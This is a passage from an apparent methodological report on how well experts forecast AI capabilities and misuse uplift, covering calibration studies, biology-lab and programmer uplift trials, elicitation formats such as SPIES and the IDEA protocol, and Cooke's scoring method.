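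Their account explains some puzzling results. In one experiment, people's 99% ranges were about as wide as their 75% ranges, which makes little sense if both express real degrees of confidence. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes work by Teigen and Jørgensen, whose participants gave 90% ranges and then estimated that far fewer than 90% of them, perhaps half, would contain the truth. Confident people should also be more surprised when they turn out to be wrong. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, by Moore and Schatz, reports this pattern with some measures of confidence but not with ranges.

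Critics reply that the participants were asked for 90% ranges. People may prefer 50% ranges in everyday conversation, but they can give wider ones when asked. If they understand the request and have a reason to get it right, a narrow range is still a mistake. The philosophers answer that most experiments give people no such reason, and that creating one is hard. If researchers pay for a 90% hit rate over ten questions, for example, participants can collect the money by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one that is certain to miss.

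A better payment rule would deduct one point for each unit of a range's width, plus 20 points for each unit by which the truth falls outside it. Raising the upper end by one unit then loses a point but saves, on average, 20 points times the chance that the truth lies above it, so participants do best to keep raising it until that chance falls to 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best strategy is to give an honest 90% range. But rewards haven't always helped in practice. Pickhardt and Wallace tried offering students course credit and, separately, giving them feedback from a scoring rule, and neither reduced the number of misses.

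The trade-off can't explain all the evidence of overconfidence. When people estimate how many of their own ranges contain the truth, they have no reason to sacrifice accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues report that these estimates consistently fall between the stated confidence and the actual hit rate. So people are less sure of their ranges than the 90% suggests, but still surer than they should be. The philosophers are probably right about part of the gap. A decision-maker needs to widen the range whatever the cause of the gap, but the evidence on question formats matters to anyone who wants better ranges from the start.

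### How much hit rates vary

An average hit rate can be a poor guide to a particular expert. In Yaniv and Foster's 95% group, the middle half of participants had hit rates between 29% and 52%. If everyone had been equally well calibrated, the middle half would have fallen between about 38% and 48% by chance on 42 questions. Much of the spread therefore reflected real differences between participants. The stretch factor needed to reach 95% also varied, with the middle half between 11 and 25, so a factor of 17 would have been too small for many participants and needlessly large for many others.

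Subject matter also makes a difference. Both groups in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment had higher hit rates on questions about the university than on questions about the IT industry. Soll and Klayman found substantial differences between subject areas and between men and women. Alpert and Raiffa had earlier concluded that telling everyone to widen their ranges wasn't enough, because people and questions varied so much.

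Hit rates can also fall quickly as people look further ahead. Pickhardt and Wallace had students manage production in a simulated factory and predict events one, two or three days away. The students' 98% ranges missed 7% of the outcomes one day ahead, 24% two days ahead and 32% three days ahead. The students didn't improve over the 17 days of the simulation. An evaluator with a good record on existing models could do much worse on a model still a year away.

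This variation matters a lot for the developer in the running example. If ranges like the panel's had a hit rate of 80%, with misses split equally between the two sides, the chance of an uplift ratio above 4, the top of the panel's range, would be 10% instead of 5%. With a hit rate of 40%, it would be 30%. The panel's experts have had little of the practice and feedback that weather forecasters get, so without a record of the experts' own hit rate, it is safer to assume 40%.

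## How well experts have predicted AI capabilities and uplift

These hit rates all come from questions that weren't about AI, but experts have also made forecasts about AI, and some of those can now be checked against results. In two sets of forecasts, people predicted how much AI would help in an experiment before anyone knew the result, which is especially close to what the developer in the running example wants from its panel.

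### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions. Participants had to work out their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into larger molecules called plasmids, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Everyone could use the internet, and the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

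5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed all three tasks. Most forecasters had expected much higher rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict both rates before the results were in: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues had also assumed success rates when they decided how many participants to recruit.

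| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Hong and colleagues' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists probably knew the most about the work, but their forecasts of both success rates were the furthest off. Both forecasts were much too high, so the errors partly canceled out and the ratio between the group's two medians was the closest to the measured ratio. A developer whose threshold is an uplift ratio could therefore rank these forecasters differently from one whose threshold is a success rate. Both rankings are uncertain. The ratio of two group medians may not match what any single virologist believed, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between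 the groups' forecasts.

The trial's result is also uncertain, because it is based on only four successes with AI and five without. By a standard formula, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13% with AI and from 3% to 14% without it. The respondents' median of 12% for the internet-only group may have been about right, but their 27% for the AI group is much less plausible. Even if the true rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, a group of 77 would have had less than a 1% chance of four or fewer successes.

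Hong and colleagues' planning assumptions show where some of the error came from. For assembling DNA, they had assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 58.5% to 85.5%, but the actual rates were about 18% without AI and 16% with it. For growing cells, they had assumed a rise from 53% to 58%, and the actual rates were 55% and 69%. They greatly overestimated AI's help with assembling DNA and may have underestimated its help with growing cells. A possible reason, based on participants' chats with the models, is that the models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task.

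Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on the measure. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached the step. An expert who expected AI to help novices get further would have predicted this result correctly, but not the number who finished.

Parry and colleagues asked respondents for values at several points of their probability distributions. They scored these on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The 15 best scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. But the published account doesn't report how often respondents' ranges contained the results. Even a hit rate based on all 12 questions would need careful interpretation, because the answers aren't independent. If laboratory work is harder than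 people think, most of the success rates will come out low together.

### A virology test that AI passed early

Experts underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a written test. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

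The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI could match the top team. The higher figure applied almost immediately, because AI reached that ability years earlier than the experts had predicted.

Part of the mistake was probably misjudging what AI could already do. AI reached the top team's level so soon after the survey that earlier models must already have been fairly close, and many of the experts may not have known how well those models did. A panel that examines a model before giving its range, as in the running example, should be less prone to this error, but it can still be wrong about what people will manage to do with the model.

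The laboratory trial illustrates that gap. The models available to novices in the AI group included o3, which matched top virologists on the test, but only about one in twenty of these novices finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They also point out that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

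Novices do much better with AI when the work is on a computer. In a study by Scale Labs and several partners, non-experts with AI outperformed experts on several tests of complex biosecurity tasks. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not provide a large uplift in the laboratory, though an expert who had seen results like those from Scale Labs might reasonably have expected one.

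### Programmers who expected AI to save time

Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help professional programmers in a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for the research organization METR and reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

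The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Thirty-four economists predicted a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut, though both groups had detailed information about the study. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so all three forecasts were well outside it.

These programmers could tell which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would change the time needed. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. A biosecurity expert could likewise be very good at judging how hard a procedure is for novices and still misjudge how much a model would help with it.

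Using AI during the study didn't correct the error either. Afterward, the programmers still believed that it had cut their time by 20%. If people can use AI for weeks and be wrong about whether it saved them time, a panel of experts who try a model for a few sessions could also be far off in judging how useful it would be to others.

The outside experts had some grounds for optimism, because earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster. But researchers had set the tasks in those experiments, and in one of them the task was to write a very basic web server. METR's programmers were working on projects that they already knew well and that averaged more than a million lines of code. The experts may have relied too much on results from easier settings.

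Becker and colleagues asked the outside experts for a single value, not a range, so this trial can't be used to measure how often experts' ranges contain the true value. They paid for accuracy, usually up to $50, but the payment fell with the square of the error. An expert whose predicted ratio of completion times was off by 0.1 lost only 50 cents, so experts had little reason to refine a forecast that seemed roughly right.

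The result soon went out of date. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of the participants who answered a survey, 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A participant in the original trial described doing something similar in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so the trial's result may also have been too unfavorable to AI.

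The programmers' forecast of a 24% time saving was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it fits the returning group's results with the tools of late 2025. An evaluator's estimate could likewise be too high for the model tested in a trial but about right for its successor a few months later.

### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments cover more questions than the two trials, but few of those questions are about uplift. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

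Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred. The experts had given a 21% chance to the score that models reached on a test of competition mathematics, 25% to the score on a test of knowledge across many subjects, and 44% to the score on a test of reading comprehension. The superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. In July 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

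These probabilities give some idea of how ranges would have done. A 90% range for the date of the gold medal leaves out the earliest 5% of the distribution. If 2.3% was the superforecasters' probability of a gold medal by 2025, their range would have started too late, while the experts' range would just have included the right year. If the other figures were the chances of scoring at least as high as the actual results, all three scores would have been inside both groups' 90% ranges. On that reading, the forecasts' main fault was being centered too low.

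The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on these AI questions, but less accurate on the success rates in the laboratory trial. The superforecasters expected less of AI each time, which could explain both results. Neither result is therefore strong evidence about which group a developer should trust.

The tournament's forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median forecast was 0.32 million tons among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the actual amount was about 0.01 million. Across all the questions whose answers were known, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

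An earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus comes closer to providing a hit rate. Metaculus combines many people's predictions into a single probability distribution for each question. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where the answers to 69 questions about AI fell within these distributions. If the distributions were calibrated, a tenth of the answers should fall in the lowest tenth, another tenth in the next, and so on. A statistical test found no clear departure from this pattern for the answers as a whole.

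The overall pattern hid errors in opposite directions. Models' test scores improved faster than Metaculus had predicted, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly. Some errors were also large. When forecasts were too optimistic about progress, more than half of the answers fell below the 10% point, compared with the one in five or so expected from calibrated forecasts. A test on 69 answers can easily miss a problem of this size, so the result is weak evidence that the ranges were wide enough. It also concerns a crowd's combined forecast, and an individual expert may do worse.

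Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made under a year ahead. That is more encouraging than the results from the students' simulated factory, where ranges got much worse within three days. But most of the forecasting questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they don't show how forecasters would do at the current pace of AI progress.

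In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

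The record therefore rose in eighteen days by most of the amount the panel had expected over eight months. The question stays open until the end of December 2026, more than seven months after METR published that result, so both medians will probably prove too low.

The answer to another of the panel's questions is disputed. A survey published in February 2026 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched them. Dominus (2026) disputes the part of the evidence that concerns questions where forecasters could see the price on a prediction market. Dominus calculates that, as of August, no forecaster on the test, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. To score experts on such a question, an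 analyst has to decide in advance what will count as the answer.

### Errors in both directions

In most of these cases, people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help in practice. It would be risky for a developer to lower its panel's range for an uplift trial because of this pattern, since the errors were large. For the laboratory trial, the respondents' medians implied an uplift ratio of 2.25, about 2.8 times the measured ratio of 0.79. If the panel in the running example made the same error, its central estimate of 2.5 would correspond to a measured ratio of about 0.9. If it were wrong by the same factor in the other direction, the measured ratio would be about 7, well above the developer's threshold of 5.

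The two uplift trials are too few to establish whether experts are more likely to overestimate or underestimate next time. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, which makes the overestimates look less like a coincidence. But the second METR experiment suggests that practical help from AI can quickly catch up with people's expectations. A developer that doesn't know which way its experts will err has a reason to widen the range on both sides, whether or not it later moves the center.

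Forecasters can also overcorrect. After Parry and colleagues told their respondents the trial's result, they asked for predictions about a repeat in 2026 with newer models and the same number of participants. The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, the only result in that range is five successes. Even if the true rate were exactly in the middle of the range, that result would occur less than one time in five. The narrow spread shows that respondents had come to agree, not how sure each of them was, and it gives little reason to expect better models to produce a result so close to the last one.

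The respondents did expect a larger uplift to increase the risk of a major human-caused outbreak. Their median estimate of that risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, the same ratio of 5 as in the running example. No trial can check that estimate. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relationship to their views on long-term risks, so a good record of predicting trial results may be little evidence of how well someone judges the danger behind a threshold.

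All of this evidence also ages quickly. The laboratory trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, those models were no longer the best available, and developers are now testing far more capable ones. The record so far doesn't include a hit rate for experts' ranges on uplift, so it can't confirm or replace the 40% that seemed safer to assume. A developer could start measuring its own panel's hit rate by asking for ranges on uplift trials already under way and checking them against the results. The trials would then serve as seed questions, the known-answer questions analysts use to test experts.

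## Asking evaluators for a range

A developer that asks its experts for ranges on upcoming uplift trials can reduce how much it has to correct those ranges later. It first needs to define the quantity precisely enough that an outsider could determine the answer, then choose a format that doesn't push people toward narrow ranges.

### Defining the quantity

Two experts asked "How much would this model help a novice make a virus?" may picture different novices, such as a biology student and someone who has never held a pipette. They may also assume different tasks, deadlines and alternatives to the model. If their ranges differ, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the model or answered different questions.

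Vague wording caused trouble in a two-hour pilot on hacking. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The experts knew only the hardest security puzzle the model could solve. The experts asked how well defended the target was, how skilled the criminals were at using AI, and how long the criminals had. Some assumed that the model could solve the puzzle every time, and others that it had done so once. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers discarded answers from two who had misread what was asked.

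In their later work, Murray and colleagues closed one of these gaps by telling experts that a model can "solve" a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, and that it mostly fails at anything harder.

A better version of the question about novices would be: "In a trial that starts on March 1 and reports on June 30, 200 adults with no laboratory training will spend eight weeks trying to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. All of them will have the internet, and a random half will also have the model without its safeguards. If you divide the share of the group with the model that completes all three tasks by the share of the other group that does, what will the ratio be?" An outsider could work out the answer from the trial's published counts.

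Even this version needs a rule for when nobody in the unaided group succeeds, because the ratio is then undefined. If 2% of people succeed unaided, this has about a 13% chance of happening in a group of 100. The developer could decide in advance to add half a success to both groups if it does.

Ratios are also easy to misread. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, asked Australian defense experts for ratios and found that some weren't sure which quantity to divide by which. The researchers switched to plain numbers for the second round.

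A developer could likewise ask for the two success rates, but it shouldn't divide the ends of one range by the ends of the other. If an expert puts the unaided rate at 2% to 10% and the rate with the model at 5% to 25%, dividing the ends gives a ratio of 0.5 to 12.5. That range is probably far too wide, because both rates will be low if the laboratory work turns out to be hard. It is better to ask, "If 4% succeed without the model, what share will succeed with it?" and to repeat the question for a lower and a higher unaided rate.

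### Three ways to ask

People usually give both ends of a range at once, when asked, for example, to give a range that they are 90% sure contains the result. The simplest alternative is to ask about each end separately. The evaluator names a ratio that they are 95% sure the result will be below, then one that they are 95% sure it will be above.

Soll and Klayman got much higher hit rates this way, but the gain isn't reliable. Haran, in *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, had 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in both formats, and the hit rate was 74% in each. The separate questions produced wider ranges, averaging 33 degrees compared with 24. But some of that difference came from a few people who gave extremely wide ranges, which raise the average width without adding many hits.

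Speirs-Bridge and colleagues split the request into four questions. The evaluator gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how likely the range is to contain the truth, from 50% to 100%. Evaluators don't have to work out what a 90% range would look like, because an analyst later rescales all the answers to a common confidence level. Haran lists this format among several that reduced overconfidence modestly but never eliminated it.

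Haran's format, subjective probability interval estimates (SPIES), has the largest measured gains. The analyst divides the whole scale into brackets, and the evaluator gives the probability that the answer lies in each one. The probabilities must add up to 100%. The evaluator has to consider every bracket, even those they give zero.

Suppose an evaluator gives these answers for the uplift ratio in the running example:

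| Ratio | Below 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | Above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6% | 26% | 34% | 18% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

To get a 90% range, Haran starts with the most probable bracket and adds its neighbors, then part of one more, until the total reaches 90%. Here that gives 0.5 to 5, which leaves a 3% chance of a lower ratio but a 7% chance of a higher one. A developer mainly worried about high ratios should instead find the 5% and 95% points, which are about 0.8 and 5.5. It can also read the 7% chance of a ratio above its threshold of 5 directly from the answers.

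Haran compared SPIES with ordinary ranges in three experiments, and the hit rates of the 90% ranges were as follows:

| Question | Both ends at once | Separate ends | SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 29% | not tested | 74% |
| Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | not tested | 77% |

SPIES removed the overconfidence almost completely in the Pittsburgh experiment, but hit rates in the other two were still well below 90%. The participants were members of the public, so biosecurity experts estimating an uplift ratio could do better or worse.

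SPIES widened people's ranges without bringing the middles closer to the truth. In the experiment on presidents, SPIES ranges were twice as wide as ordinary ones, 36 years against 18. A developer therefore shouldn't apply a stretch factor derived from ordinary ranges to SPIES ranges, because they already include some of the widening it would add.

The analyst's choice of brackets also affects the ranges. In the Washington experiment, Haran varied the length of the scale and the number of brackets. Every version beat ordinary ranges, but fewer and broader brackets led to wider ranges. Evaluators may also take the scale as a hint. If the top bracket is "above 6", they may infer that the developer thinks such a ratio is unlikely, and they may infer the opposite if the brackets run up to 20. Using the same brackets every time at least keeps this influence constant, so the evaluators' past hit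 rate remains a fair guide.

Practice with SPIES may also improve ordinary ranges. People who had used it for eight presidents gave ordinary ranges averaging 21 years wide for the next eight, versus 16 years for people who hadn't used it yet. But in Haran's later experiments, this effect appeared only under some conditions, so practicing with SPIES isn't a substitute for using it.

### The IDEA protocol

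These formats apply to one person answering alone. Developers usually consult several experts, and the order in which those experts think, talk and answer can matter as much as the wording. In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), the experts first study the question and estimate privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss the reasons with a facilitator. Finally, each expert privately makes a second estimate, and an analyst combines these, usually with equal weights.

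The experts discuss their answers to expose misreadings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree or change their answers. In the running example, the panel agreed on a single range, so the developer can't tell whether every member believed 1.5 to 4 or some gave way to the others. Under IDEA, the developer would have each member's range from before and after the discussion.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in a real assessment for the Australian Department of Defence. The department was considering an aircraft that its forces had never flown, which the researchers call the "Skua", and wanted to know how many it would lose in use. Other countries had records of their losses, so the experts had to judge how losses would differ under Australian conditions. Typically, they were asked how many Skuas Australia would lose to aircrew inexperience if a foreign air force with a fleet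 of the same size had lost a certain number that way.

Because nobody could check the answers to the 17 questions of this kind, the researchers mixed in 15 test questions on related subjects, such as past equipment failures and weather. They later dropped one that duplicated another. Experts answered in spreadsheets over two and a half weeks, using the four questions from Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, and then attended one of two two-day workshops.

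Of 113 people invited, 23 agreed to take part and 20 completed both rounds. The researchers then excluded 11 who had seen or already knew sources for some of the test answers, which left nine experts. Some of the 11 had opened links in the questionnaire, thinking they were background reading.

Before the discussion, a typical expert's 90% ranges contained the correct answer to 5 of the 14 test questions, or 36%. These experts had used a format designed to reduce overconfidence, but their hit rate was no better than that of people in other studies who gave both ends of a range at once. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise seemed to predict who did well, though nine people are too few to rule out a connection.

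Discussion helped eight of the nine experts, whose hit rates rose by a median of 18 percentage points, or two to three extra hits each. That would take an expert from 36% to just over half. The extra hits seem to have come mostly from better-placed ranges. Seven experts' best guesses moved closer to the truth, while five experts narrowed their ranges and four widened them. A developer that holds a discussion may need a smaller shift afterward, but it shouldn't assume that its experts have become more cautious.

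Averaging the experts' probability distributions helped much more. Even before the discussion, the combined 90% ranges contained 13 of the 14 answers (93%). They were about twice as wide as a typical expert's ranges because they covered the experts' disagreements as well as each expert's own uncertainty. Doubling the width of one expert's ranges might not have worked as well, since the combined best estimates were also more accurate than those of all but one expert.

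The 93% is uncertain because it rests on only 14 questions. A method with a true hit rate of 75% would get 13 or more hits about one time in ten. The figure for individual experts may also be slightly too low. The way the researchers adjusted the answers for their software guaranteed that every expert would miss one question. Without that question, the typical hit rate would have been 5 out of 13, or 38%. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap in hit rate between one expert and nine.

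The notes a second facilitator took during the discussions listed more than 200 factors that could raise or lower the losses. A developer could keep a similar list from its own panel and, if a trial result falls outside the range, check whether the experts had overlooked the cause or had considered it but given it too little weight.

### What experts on AI and hacking were asked

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol and the four questions to estimate how much AI would help a ransomware gang attack small companies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part.

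The experts saw a full description of the attack, historical data, and the team's estimates of how often each step succeeds without AI. They also saw tasks from two tests of hacking skill. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programs that pay people to find them. For each of five tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve, then estimated how likely the gang would be to complete a given step with that model, or how many gangs would attempt such attacks.

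For each estimate, an expert gave the lowest and highest "realistically" plausible values, a best guess and a confidence from 50% to 100%, with written reasons. Ten quantities for each of five tasks could have meant 50 estimates per round, so the team left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts worked alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, then worked alone again. Murray and colleagues estimate that one such attack scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. They used AI-simulated panels for their other eight scenarios.

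The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while damage has no upper limit. An uplift ratio also has no fixed upper limit when unaided success is rare, so a developer should expect its experts to differ more about the ratio than about the success rates used to calculate it.

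The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who took the others' views seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so the width of some experts' ranges was almost unrelated to how unusual their views were, though this isn't a test of calibration. Some answers were also odd. One expert's estimate was a third of the no-AI figure, as if the expert had overlooked it, and another gave the same number for all five tasks.

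The earlier pilot shows how discussion can mislead. Murray and colleagues split the experts into two groups, and each expert gave a single probability rather than a range. They all started from a 25% chance that the criminals would succeed without AI. On the fourth of five puzzles, the three experts left in one group answered 40%, 55% and 60% before talking and 55%, 60% and 60% after. The two in the other group moved from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The answers within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25.

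The groups had settled on different arguments. One held that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The other argued that contest puzzles are much tidier than real malware development. A developer who consulted only one of these groups would have seen close agreement and might have mistaken it for accuracy. A developer with enough experts can guard against this by holding two separate discussions and comparing the results.

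Discussion can also help experts catch obvious mistakes. One expert first answered 75% for the easiest puzzle, then lowered this to 30%, close to everyone else's answer. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, because some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each harder puzzle.

Neither hacking study included questions with known answers, so neither can be used to calculate a hit rate. The experts in the larger study used the same four questions and protocol as the Australian defense experts, whose individual ranges still missed about half the time after discussion. Without evidence to the contrary, a decision-maker should assume that an individual expert's ranges on AI and hacking are also much too narrow.

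### Finding people who know both fields

An expert who uses a model's test score to estimate how much it would help an attacker needs to understand both AI and the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that this shrinks the pool of qualified people. Murray and colleagues expect the shortage to be worse in biology, which has less in common with AI than cybersecurity does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from domain experts among the obstacles to modeling AI risk.

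The experts in both hacking studies were told what a model could do, but they still had to infer its general usefulness from one task, and the two groups in the pilot made that inference differently. A biosecurity panel could avoid some of that inference by trying the model, or by reading transcripts of novices using it, before giving any ranges.

Low participation shrinks the pool further. In both the Australian study and the larger hacking study, only about one in five of the people approached took part. A developer that needs a biosecurity panel for every new model will therefore probably have to return to the same few experts, which will let it build a record for each of them.

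## Testing evaluators with Cooke's method

Once a developer has a record of its experts' past ranges, it needs a way to score them. The best-known way is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that analysts have since applied it to more than a hundred expert panels. The experts answer questions of interest, which the decision depends on (such as the uplift ratio in the running example), and seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

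### The calibration score

For each question, an expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point, which divide the scale into four bins. Over many questions, a calibrated expert should find 5% of the answers below the 5% point, 45% between the 5% point and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% point, and 5% above the 95% point. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Suppose a member of the biosecurity panel answers ten seed questions. Three true answers fall below the expert's 5% point, two fall in each of the middle bins, and three fall above the 95% point. The observed shares are s = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), so the hit rate is 40%, the figure that seemed safe to assume for the panel.

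The analyst measures the mismatch between s and p with relative information, I(s, p), which is zero when the two match exactly. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies each bin's observed share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected share, then adds the four results. Each outer bin contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.54, and each inner bin contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about −0.16, for a total of about 0.75.

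Multiplying this total by 2N, where N is the number of questions, gives a statistic of about 15. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the fourth share is fixed once the other three are known. The expert's calibration score is the chance of a value of 15 or more under this distribution, which is about 0.002. A calibrated expert would do this badly in only about one of every 500 sets of ten questions.

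Other results on ten questions give very different scores:

| Below 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above 95% point | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 13.9 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

The expert with nine answers between the median and the 95% point has a hit rate of exactly 90% but scores only 0.003, because every answer was higher than the expert's median. That expert's ranges need to move up, while the expert with three misses on each side needs wider ranges. Their scores are almost the same, so telling these two problems apart requires the counts.

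Small differences between good scores mean little. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who gave identical 90% ranges on ten questions, but one of them put four medians exactly on the true answers. Because an answer equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, that expert scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above a level such as 0.05 as good, without reading much into the exact value.

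Ten questions are also a weak test. An analyst who treats three misses as a sign of overconfidence will wrongly flag 7% of calibrated experts. The analyst will catch about 95% of experts whose true hit rate is 50%, but only 62% of those whose true hit rate is 70%. With thirty questions, the analyst could raise the threshold to six misses, keep the false alarms at 7%, and catch 92% of the experts with a 70% hit rate. So ten questions can expose the severe overconfidence that psychologists usually find, but a good score is poor evidence that an expert's ranges are wide enough.

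The chi-squared curve is only an approximation, and Hanea and Nane found that it fits poorly with ten questions. An exact calculation shows that a calibrated expert scores below 0.05 about 3% of the time, rather than the 5% given by the approximation. That error is too small to explain why real experts score so low. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, most of which used ten seed questions. Only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001.

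Longer tests are more demanding, so scores are comparable only when they are based on the same number of questions. Suppose an expert has answered forty questions over several years, with six misses on each side of the range and the hits split evenly around the median. The expert's hit rate is 70%, and the score is about 0.006. To compare this expert with a newcomer who has answered ten questions, the analyst keeps the expert's shares of hits and misses but sets N, the number of questions, to ten, which raises the score to 0.38. A developer that skipped this step would penalize its most experienced panelists for having a longer record.

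### Information, the cutoff and the weights

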